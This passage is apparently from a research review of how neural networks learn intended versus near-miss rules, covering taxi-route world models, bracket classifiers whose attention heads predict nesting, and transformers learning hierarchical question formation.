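The values in the first column are rounded up because no model was perfect. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. All three models had learned the city according to the standard checks. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but half of the time it treated two routes to the same state differently. Its compression score would have been 100% if the experimenters had compared only the next turn.

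They then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, always leaving the destination within reach. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
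| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell to 0.51.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever they fit and adds a false one only when a turn would otherwise be impossible. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly corrupted valid routes at the model's own error rate and got a map much closer to the real one. This rules out evenly scattered errors as the explanation for the strange map, but not errors that cluster in particular situations.

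### A correct map and a lost position

The random-walk model probably did learn a street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a largely correct one in its activations. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits to get a characteristic direction. By comparing new activations with these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

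The directions also influence what the model does. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the one for a different intersection next to the goal. The model then chose the turn that leads to the goal from the substituted position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

Of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, 94 failed the compression test. In all 146, the activations at the end of both routes pointed to the correct shared intersection. The failures arise later, as the model continues the route. The problem is worst when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its goal, which hardly ever happens in training. The signal for the current intersection then weakens. About 4,500 directions are packed mostly into 244 dimensions, so they overlap,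 and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest.

One test kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for the nearest destinations and 0.17 for the farthest, although in 419 of the 420 cases the right intersection could be read from the activations at the end of both routes. The score is also strict, because a pair fails if even one of about 1,800 predictions (30 continuations of around 60 moves each) falls below the threshold. If these failures were independent, a rate of one in 2,600 predictions would fail half of all pairs.

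When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, making up about a third of the shortfall, and success on adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%.

The compression test therefore correctly detected that the random-walk model departs from the intended rule, but "incoherent map" was the wrong diagnosis. The failure looks more like a loss of competence on long rides than like competent pursuit of some other rule. For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence agrees much better with the low scores, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections. The 2024 probe had scored above 0.9 on both models, so this evidence depends a good deal on the method used to read the activations.

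Part of the original result also came from stopping training early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, went through the random walks six times instead of once, because one pass had not been enough for performance to level off. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives, including their own method, NextLat, which also trains the transformer to predict its next internal state:

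| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next symbol only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several symbols ahead (MTP) | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several symbols ahead, another method (JTP) | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 95% |

Across these four models, robustness to detours poorly matches the scores from Vafa and colleagues, who had cited a match between the two as a sign that the scores measure the right thing. Compared with ordinary training, JTP has half the compression score but copes with detours slightly better, and MTP has the same compression score but copes far better. For models trained on shortest paths, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several symbols ahead improves both measures.

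### Legal moves, likely moves and the threshold

The tests require two things. The first is query access to the true automaton, to generate pairs of sequences that lead to the same state and to check which continuations are legal. This limits them to domains where somebody can write the automaton down, although they never have to list its states. The second is the threshold, since a trained model hardly ever gives any symbol a probability of exactly zero. The random-walk taxi model's scores change considerably with it:

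| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

These figures come from a smaller sample than the main results, which is why the value here is 0.46 rather than 0.50. No setting gives a perfect score on all three, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the verdict is stable. But a model that scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 seems much closer to the true automaton than one that fails half of its compression tests. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, use no cut-off between accepted and rejected symbols. They require the model's predictions to differ by at most ε after two sequences that lead to the same state, and by at least δ on the relevant continuations after two sequences that lead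 to different states.

A threshold also fails to separate illegal moves from moves that are merely unlikely. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score badly on distinction recall even if it contained a flawless map. This makes the shortest-path model's score of 0.20 hard to interpret. The model's collapse under detours is better evidence, because that test used the model's own preferred turns and no threshold.

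The same problem affects the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two perform about equally well on next-move accuracy and on probes for the board. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a model of their games will give many legal moves a low probability, which lowers recall. This explains the compression score less well, because the merits of a move depend on the board and not on how the game got there. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game model.

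Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by searching for failures directly. They trained 24 chess models and had an adversary play against each one. The adversary always plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply, and it wins if the model's top choice is ever illegal. This method needs only a list of the legal moves in each position, so the rules do not have to be expressible as a finite automaton.

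The adversary forced illegal moves from all 24 models. One of them, trained on ten million random games, belongs to a group whose top moves were legal at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary testing. The adversary forced it into an illegal move in 97% of games. Random legal moves did so in 67%, and the "least likely legal move" of the taxi experiment in only 52%, so a detour test can badly understate how fragile a model is. The models trained on large collections of skilled games seemed more robust. The adversary succeeded against one of these, trained on 16 million human games, less than 40% of the time after ordinary openings, but 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves. Some of the failures were due to game length, since many models broke down as soon as a game ran longer than any in training.

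Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing the moves that most disturbed a probe for the board position, but this worked poorly. In models trained on the three largest data sets, at least 80% of the illegal moves this method provoked were also illegal on the board decoded by the probe. The decoded board was accurate, but the model apparently didn't use it to pick its moves. There is better evidence that the taxi model uses its map, because editing the map changed the model's turns.

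### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating plans consistent with the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those plans. Because the researchers had no access to these models' probabilities for single symbols, they had each model reason step by step and then answer whether a further statement was possible. To test compression, they gave each model two different lists of statements that allow the same seating plans and checked whether its answers about five further statements agreed.

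GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The highest compression precision in the paper's table was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%. The other models had compression precision between 0.08 and 0.35, and none had a distinction recall above 0.57.

These numbers are less damning than they look, because ordinary reasoning errors could explain GPT-4's score without any confusion about which plans remain open. A model that judged each statement independently and was wrong 16% of the time would agree with itself on all five in about 21% of cases, the same as GPT-4.

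Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models, so it is best read as a historical result. The closest work to a repeat is *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives GPT-5, Qwen3.5 and other models matched pairs of ordering puzzles and scores their answers for both accuracy and invariance.

### Fine-tuning a model to see what structure it assumes

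A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changes the question from what a model predicts to how it learns. If a model has organized its inputs by the true states, then after a little training on a new task it should extrapolate by state. The "inductive bias probe" tests this as follows:

1. Give every state of the true automaton a random label, 0 or 1.
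2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences labelled in this way.
3. Record its predictions on other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different labellings.

The R-IB score measures how often the model gives the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same state. The D-IB score measures how often it gives different predictions for sequences that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The probe doesn't require a probability threshold or access to the model's activations.

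They first applied it to a walker on a line with five positions. All the models they tested made legal moves 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

Vafa and colleagues then guessed that, in place of the true state, the models were using the set of legal next moves, which different Othello boards can share. The results supported this guess for all five kinds of network. On Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. Here the probe both detects a failure and identifies a rule, close to the true one, that the network partly follows. Someone still has to think of that rule first, which Vafa and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

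The Othello transformer scored no better on the probe than the same architecture without any pre-training, which reached 0.71 and 0.84. Yet pre-training helped a great deal on new tasks that depend on the board, raising accuracy at identifying which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%. Across all the networks, the probe's scores correlated with success on such tasks at between 0.46 and 0.97, depending on the task and the measure. Grouping states by their legal moves also doesn't prove that a model fails to distinguish the states themselves. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues could tell almost every intersection apart, even though they found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. That similarity limits the damage when the model mistakes one intersection for another.

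In the 2025 study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces. A program that searched for formulas to fit its predictions found a different meaningless law for each of five samples. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from a simple comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities. Three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when given ten force values and asked to fill in the rest, though they were not told that the values were forces.

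*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the set-up. The original model represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the symbols formed only a rough map of space, and a model cannot represent the law of gravity without distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. Their transformer then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path so far, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton's theory does. Both rules predict the same orbit for a single planet around a fixed sun, so the length of the attention window determined which one the transformer learned.

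## Bracket classifiers that count or check nesting

In the orbit experiments, the length of a transformer's attention window determined which of two equally accurate rules it learned. Bracket classifiers take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat this kind of experiment hundreds of times, count how often each rule emerges, and score a detector against the results. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on bracket strings that fit both the Equal-Count rule and the Nested rule. They then used only ordinary strings to try to tell which rule each transformer had learned.

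### The data and the models

Both rules depend on depth, the running count of opening minus closing brackets. Let d(j) be the depth after j symbols. Equal-Count accepts a string of n symbols if d(n) = 0, and Nested also requires d(j) ≥ 0 at every position j. Li and colleagues use the Nested rule to grade answers on strings where the two rules disagree, so Nested is the intended rule here.

To make a string, they draw an even length between 2 and 40, with an average of 21. For a training string that both rules accept, they pick a random balanced string of that length. For one that both rules reject, they choose each bracket at random, with opening and closing equally likely, and discard the string if it has equal numbers of each. For a distinguishing string, they shuffle equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discard the result if it is balanced. They also drop duplicates, which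 makes long strings more common than they were in the original draw of lengths. The training set has 200,000 different strings, and each model sees all of them five times. They test the models on two sets of 1,000 strings, one ordinary and one distinguishing.

Each model reads a string between a start marker and an end marker, and classifies it at the end marker. The models have one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also set weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights towards zero during training unless they help to fit the data, to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations they trained 15 models, using five sets of random starting weights and three random orders of the data. The models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and training them took about 25 hours of computing on H100 chips. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy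 on ordinary strings.

### Three rules and many mixtures

A model's rejection rate is the share of the 1,000 distinguishing strings that it rejects. A model that only counts brackets rejects 0% of them, and one that checks nesting rejects 100%.

| Layers | Models | Reject no distinguishing string | Judge by the first symbol | Reject at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
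| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| All | 270 | 66 | 18 | 28 |

Only three of the 270 models rejected every distinguishing string. By the strictest standard, the other 267 had not learned the intended rule despite near-perfect test scores, and a detector that flagged every model would have been right 99% of the time. A more useful task for a detector is to find the models that come close to checking nesting.

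The table leaves out 158 models. Eleven of them have one layer and count almost perfectly. The others have two or three layers, and many follow neither rule closely. Li and colleagues map the models by their answers and see separate clusters for counting, nesting and judging by the first symbol, but the first two are broad. Only 53% of the models reached a rejection rate of at most 20%, or at least 80%, and stayed there for almost all of their remaining training.

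Depth has a large effect on which rule a model learns. One-layer models never learn to check nesting, two-layer models usually lean towards it, and three-layer models vary the most. Weight decay pushes two-layer models towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay favours the simpler rule, unless which rule is simpler depends on the number of layers. The number of heads per layer makes no significant difference. Li and colleagues also trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) on the same task. All of them rejected more than 60% of the distinguishing strings, so none had learned only to count.

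Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell which rule it follows, because chance also affects the result. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, often moved the rejection rate by ten percentage points or more, and in extreme cases by more than 90.

Models also take different amounts of time to settle on each rule. At the start of training, they tend to reject distinguishing strings, probably because the rejected training strings are much more varied than the accepted ones. A model can settle on counting as soon as its accuracy on ordinary strings levels off, but models that settle on nesting often do so long afterwards. If an experimenter stops training when the ordinary test score stops improving, the model may not have settled on a rule yet.

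### Eighteen models that look at the first symbol

The 18 models that use what Li and colleagues call the First-Symbol heuristic accept a distinguishing string if it begins with `(` and reject it if it begins with `)`. They therefore reject about 55% of these strings. Half of all strings of length 2m with equal numbers of `(` and `)` begin with `)`. Removing the balanced strings, which all begin with `(` and make up 1/(m + 1) of the total, raises that share to (m + 1)/(2m), which is exactly 55% at length 20.

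The heuristic alone would wrongly accept about half of the ordinary strings that both rules reject. The 18 models almost never make this mistake, so they must also use other information on those strings. Li and colleagues propose a "vestigial circuit" as the explanation. They suggest that the network learns to check the first symbol early in training and later learns to suppress this check on ordinary strings, but that the suppression doesn't extend to distinguishing strings.

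Two observations support this. First, all 18 models are among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, while all 60 one-layer models trained with it learned to count. Weight decay should remove circuits that no longer help to fit the training data. Second, many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period when their rejection rate was near 55% and they were already at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues confirmed, at the five points where they had saved copies of the models, that models with this rate almost always judged by the first symbol. The evidence is still indirect, because they did not locate the circuit itself.

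The rule "accept if the totals are equal and the first symbol is `(`" is a simpler description of the same behaviour. It fits every training string, because every balanced string begins with `(`, and it also matches the 18 models' answers on distinguishing strings. A network that follows it has learned a third rule that fits the training data, requiring d(j) ≥ 0 only at j = 1, and has nothing to suppress. Weight decay could remove the first-symbol condition for the same reason that it would remove a leftover circuit, so the two observations don't favour either description.

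Li and colleagues did not design their experiment to include this near-miss rule, whichever description of it is right. They noticed it because 18 models gave nearly identical answers and formed a tight, separate cluster. A single model with a rejection rate of 55% would look as if it were guessing. Someone with only that model could easily mistake competent use of a wrong rule for a loss of competence unless they checked which strings it rejects.

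### Attention heads that track violations

A violation is a position where the depth is below zero. A model that checks nesting must be sensitive to violations, so Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend differently to violations than to other positions. They examined each head's attention to every bracket from the end marker, where the model outputs its classification.

A head tracks violations on a given string if a single attention threshold t separates them from all other positions. Either every violation receives attention of at least t and every other position receives less, or the reverse. If 5 of 20 positions are violations and the attention weights are in random order, the chance of such a separation is only about one in 7,800.

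The full detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary strings.
2. Keep the strings that contain both violations and other positions.
3. For each head, check whether it tracks violations on at least 80% of these strings.
4. If at least one head passes, predict that the model follows the Nested rule.

The strings kept in the second step all have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, because balanced strings contain no violations and the distinguishing strings are held back. The network can reject the kept strings by counting alone, so the detector looks for signs of a distinction that the network doesn't need in order to answer correctly.

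Nearly all violation-tracking heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head always pays more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a depth below zero, and otherwise pays more attention to the positions without violations. The following strings show the difference:

| String | Depth | Possible in training? | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
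|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | yes | symbols 3 and 4 | symbols 3 and 4 |
| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | yes | symbol 1 | symbols 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | no | symbol 3 | symbols 1, 2 and 4 |

Of the models with at least one violation-tracking head, 81% have only the sign-matching type, 9% have only the violation-detecting type and 8% have both. Violation-tracking heads never occur in the first layer, so one-layer models have none. This is consistent with one-layer models never learning to check nesting.

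### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a violation-tracking head lean towards nesting (the detector's precision), and 68% of those that lean towards nesting have such a head (its recall). Li and colleagues count a model as leaning towards nesting if its rejection rate is above 50%. This standard is generous enough that even the 18 First-Symbol models would have met it if the calculation had included one-layer models. At most three of the models with a violation-tracking head would meet a standard of perfect nesting.

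To detect misgeneralization, one could flag the models without a violation-tracking head. If half of the 180 models lean towards nesting, and precision and recall are the same as before, this would flag about 116 models. These would include about 97% of the counting models, but a quarter of the flagged models would lean towards nesting. The absence of a violation-tracking head is therefore only moderate evidence of counting, though its presence is good evidence of nesting.

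Li and colleagues chose the pattern and calculated these scores on the same population of models. In a later revision, they also tested how well several kinds of evidence predict which rule a model follows, using models held out from the fitting. One detector uses the violation-tracking heads as before. Another uses 15 summary statistics of attention on ordinary strings, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, which can be calculated without knowing where the violations are. The third, a baseline, uses only the hyperparameters set before training (depth, heads per layer and weight decay). The table gives the AUROC of each, with the models in the nesting cluster as the positive cases.

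| Evidence | Random models held out | A whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 15 attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column of scores, Li and colleagues fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120, repeating this 50 times. The baseline easily scores highest without examining the networks. It was fitted on other models with the same depth and weight decay, so it can base its predictions on their results. A third of the models also have only one layer, and none of these checks nesting, so depth alone is enough to predict their behavior.

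For the second column, they held out all 30 models that share one combination of depth and weight decay. Only six of the nine combinations contain both nesting models and others, so only these six can be scored. The baseline falls almost to chance (0.5), while both kinds of attention evidence keep some predictive power.

This comparison matters most because it is closer to the situation where someone would need a detector. Someone with one network, trained in a new way, has no collection of similar networks whose behaviour on distinguishing inputs is already known. With such a collection, they would also have those inputs and could test the new network on them directly.

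The second column also shows whether a detector can distinguish models trained in almost the same way. Within each group of 30, the only hyperparameter that varies is the number of heads per layer, which has no significant effect on the rule. The baseline therefore has almost nothing to rank the models by, so its score of 0.54 is almost inevitable. The attention evidence does better because it reflects chance differences between individual networks.

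The violation-tracking detector isn't fitted to any models, so overfitting can't explain its fall from 0.85 to 0.73. The first score was probably higher because it included many easy comparisons between models of different depths. The second is a better estimate of how much looking inside a network adds to knowing its hyperparameters, although six settings are a small sample. An AUROC of 0.73 is also modest. For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the average of the share of nesting models it recognizes and the share of other models it correctly excludes, so a detector that recognized half of the nesting models and wrongly included 4% of the others would score 0.73.

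The two internal detectors have different requirements. Running a small network on 1,000 strings takes almost no compute, but to define a violation-tracking head, someone has to know the intended rule and guess how it might show up in attention. The 15 statistics don't require that guess, but they do require many similar models whose rules are already known, and establishing those rules requires distinguishing inputs. The two detectors' similar scores suggest that the violation-tracking head is one readable sign of a broader difference in attention.

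### What happens when the heads are disabled

A head that predicts nesting doesn't necessarily help the model check it. Li and colleagues tested this with ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They flattened the attention in every head at once, so that each position drew equally on all earlier positions and no head could single out violations. They changed all heads so that every model underwent the same intervention. Flattening doesn't by itself rule out checking nesting, because a 2023 proof shows that nearly uniform attention is enough for the task.

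In models with violation-detecting heads, flattening lowered the rejection rate, as expected if those heads help check nesting. In models with sign-matching heads, it raised the rejection rate. The models checked nesting better without these heads, even though the heads are more common in models that lean towards nesting. Li and colleagues found the same two effects when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern, and weaker effects when they disabled one head at a time.

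One possible reason is that every distinguishing string ends at depth zero, where a sign-matching head by definition favours the positions without violations and so draws attention away from the evidence for rejection. Li and colleagues conjecture that such heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

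These ablation results depend on how the heads are classified. Here Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on distinguishing strings, whereas the detector classifies them by their behaviour on ordinary strings. The two classifications often disagree. Of the heads that track violations on ordinary strings, 23% no longer do so reliably on distinguishing strings, and 25% of the sign-matching heads become violation-detecting heads. When Li and colleagues classified the heads on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to lower the rejection rate, so the heads that the detector uses seem, on the whole, to support nesting. Heads that accompany nesting while suppressing it appear only when heads are classified on distinguishing strings. That classification also makes a worse detector, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of only 0.53.

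Flattening all attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on distinguishing strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data. The correlation may also be weak partly because the effect on ordinary strings barely varies. Either way, finding that an ablation has no effect on ordinary strings is weak evidence that the mechanism is unimportant elsewhere.

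### Prediction without causal explanation

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a network's behaviour and explaining its causes are separate aims. Researchers often test an account of a network's internals by intervening on the part it describes, and reject the account if the output doesn't change as expected. Li and colleagues propose testing whether the account correctly predicts what the network does with unseen inputs. They compare their view to instrumentalism, the position in the philosophy of science that a theory can be good because it predicts well, whether or not the things it describes are real. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same five researchers, had already used the bracket task to challenge the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

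Learning to check nesting might leave a recognizable trace in a network's attention even if the network's classifications don't depend on that trace. Similarly, a barometer predicts storms, although moving its needle doesn't affect the weather. A reliable trace would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the network on unfamiliar strings.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that such claims could reveal failures before they show up in behaviour. They assess common methods and judge that attention patterns fail all three standards. The bracket detector is a counterexample on prediction, at least in one small setting, because its predictions about unseen inputs were mostly correct.

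The best objection to such a prediction is that nobody knows when it will stop working. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence that two things occur together doesn't justify claims that changing one changes the other. Li and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only to predict. But Joshi and colleagues also argue that success on a test is informative only if it picks out structure that matters beyond that test. A merely correlational sign may stop working under new conditions, and it's impossible to say which conditions without knowing why it worked. For example, a barometer carried up a mountain shows falling pressure even in fine weather. People can correct for this because they know what a barometer measures, but nobody knows the equivalent for violation-tracking heads.

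Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a large language model in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that features that causally affect the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted whether it would answer correctly on altered inputs better than other features did. Predicting individual answers from one model is a different task from predicting the general rule that each of many models follows, but the result still suggests that a causal feature is the safer choice when one is available.

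The bracket results partly support the objection. The heads identified on ordinary strings tend to support nesting, so the detector may work partly because it picks up causes of the behaviour it predicts. That would make it a poor example of prediction without causation. Li and colleagues are also cautious about generalizing the reversal. They call the bracket result an existence proof, and disabling the predictive heads in their 79 question-forming models changed almost nothing.

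Answering the objection requires a test under changed conditions. Holding out a combination of depth and weight decay is one such test, but all of Li and colleagues' models learned from the same mix of strings. Wang and Murfet showed how much that mix matters by training 100 new models on each of three mixes, all with three layers, four heads per layer and a weight decay of 0.001. None of the mixes contained distinguishing strings.

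With the original mix, the average rejection rate was 31%. For the second mix, Wang and Murfet added "almost nested" strings, which are balanced apart from two extra closing brackets at the end. The average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. For the third, they added "almost equal" strings, whose totals differ by two and whose depth is mostly below zero. The average rose to 50%.

Wang and Murfet had picked these strings by estimating how each training string affects the local learning coefficient of each solution, since training should favour the solution with the lower coefficient. As they had predicted, the "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient for nesting models and left it nearly unchanged for counting models. They had meant the "almost equal" strings to raise it for counting models, but these strings worked differently, lowering it for all models and most for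 the nesting ones.

These 300 models have identical hyperparameters, so a detector that looks only at hyperparameters would give them all the same score. Precision would also change drastically, because none of the 100 models trained with "almost nested" strings checks nesting, and every one of them that the attention detector passed would be a mistake. If violation-tracking heads disappeared along with the nesting rule, that would be good evidence that they are tied to it. If the heads remained in models that only count, the detector would work only for the mix of training strings on which Li and colleagues developed it.

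## Sentence models that learn one of two grammar rules

Li and colleagues also tested their approach on a second task, using 79 language models that write English questions word by word. Unlike the 270 bracket classifiers, these models all have the same depth and training settings. They differ essentially only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, so a detector cannot succeed just by picking up on depth or weight decay. The task comes from linguistics research that has produced most of what is known about how such models come to follow a rule and how that rule can change during training.

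### Two ways to form a question

To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "don't" to the front. The correct rule, MOVE-MAIN, moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into clauses. A simpler rule, MOVE-FIRST, moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Researchers call MOVE-MAIN hierarchical and MOVE-FIRST linear.

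| Statement | MOVE-MAIN | MOVE-FIRST | Asked as a question in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My dog does dance | Does my dog dance? | Does my dog dance? | yes |
| My dog does like the ravens that do dance | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? | Does my dog like the ravens that do dance? | yes |
| My dog who doesn't sing does dance | Does my dog who doesn't sing dance? | Doesn't my dog who sing does dance? | no |

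MOVE-MAIN is the intended rule, MOVE-FIRST is the near-miss rule, and the third statement is a distinguishing input.

Later studies build on the version of the task in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). An artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary generates the statements, and each ends in a marker that indicates whether the network should turn it into a question or copy it unchanged. About half of the 100,000 training examples are copies. These include statements like the third one, so the network has trained on that type of sentence but never on turning one into a question. This is an advantage over the bracket data, in which strings like `)(` never appeared, so a network might treat them oddly just because they are unfamiliar.

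Most studies score only the first word of the question. For the third statement, "Does" counts as MOVE-MAIN and "Doesn't" as MOVE-FIRST. McCoy and colleagues chose this measure because their networks often cut sentences short or confused similar words, so they rarely produced the whole question predicted by either rule. But the first word was almost always one of the statement's two auxiliaries. A score near 0% therefore means that the network is applying MOVE-FIRST rather than guessing, since guessing among the four auxiliaries "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" would give about 25%.

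Studies usually count a network as having learned MOVE-MAIN if it picks the right auxiliary, even if the rest of the question is wrong. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack memory, in which the last item stored is the first to come out. One of these networks got 32% of distinguishing questions entirely right, which they contrast with a typical 0% in earlier work.

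### Which networks learn the hierarchical rule

The task goes back to an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Children rarely hear questions that rule out MOVE-FIRST, he claimed, yet they all learn MOVE-MAIN, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on hierarchical structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are. McCoy and colleagues asked what would give a neural network this bias. They trained 100 copies each of nine recurrent designs, which combined three types of recurrent unit with three forms of attention. (In these networks, attention lets the part that writes the output look back at the hidden states for earlier words, chosen either by position or by content.) The table gives the median first-word accuracy on distinguishing sentences:

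| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Switching from attention by position to attention by content makes the simple network more hierarchical but the GRU much less so. Scores also vary widely with the seed, from 0.17 to 0.90 for simple networks with attention by content.

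A second task showed that even the networks with high scores had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with its subject ("swims"), but the training examples fit equally well with a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun, which here would give "swim". Eight of the nine designs overwhelmingly followed the nearest noun, and the ninth failed the ordinary test. The only design that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks had the correct grammatical tree of each sentence built into its computation, and it scored 0.99 and 0.94. The rule a type of network learns on one task is therefore poor evidence of which rule it will learn on another.

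### The hierarchical rule can arrive late

Transformers at first seemed to learn MOVE-FIRST too. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon, when accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off. At that point, Murty and colleagues' best models averaged below 40% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules, but this rose to nearly 90% when they trained for 300,000 steps in total. They call this "structural grokking", after the earlier finding that some networks begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training data. Among models with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth learned MOVE-MAIN most often.

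The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives. Only language modelling, which trains the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question, consistently led to hierarchical rules across the paper's five tasks. On question formation, its accuracy averaged about 75% over five seeds, with some reaching 100%. Networks trained to predict only the question did worse, although they were just as accurate on ordinary sentences. A GRU also learned MOVE-MAIN when trained as a language model, so the objective may explain some of McCoy and colleagues' negative results.

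### Does tree structure inside the network predict the rule?

Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would show which models learn the hierarchical rule. Their main candidate measures how closely a transformer's computation resembles a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. It works as follows:

1. Take every stretch of neighbouring words in a sentence, and compare the network's representation of it in context with its representation without the rest of the sentence. A small difference suggests that the network processes that stretch as a unit.
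2. Among all the ways of grouping the sentence into nested phrases, find the tree whose phrases have the smallest total difference.
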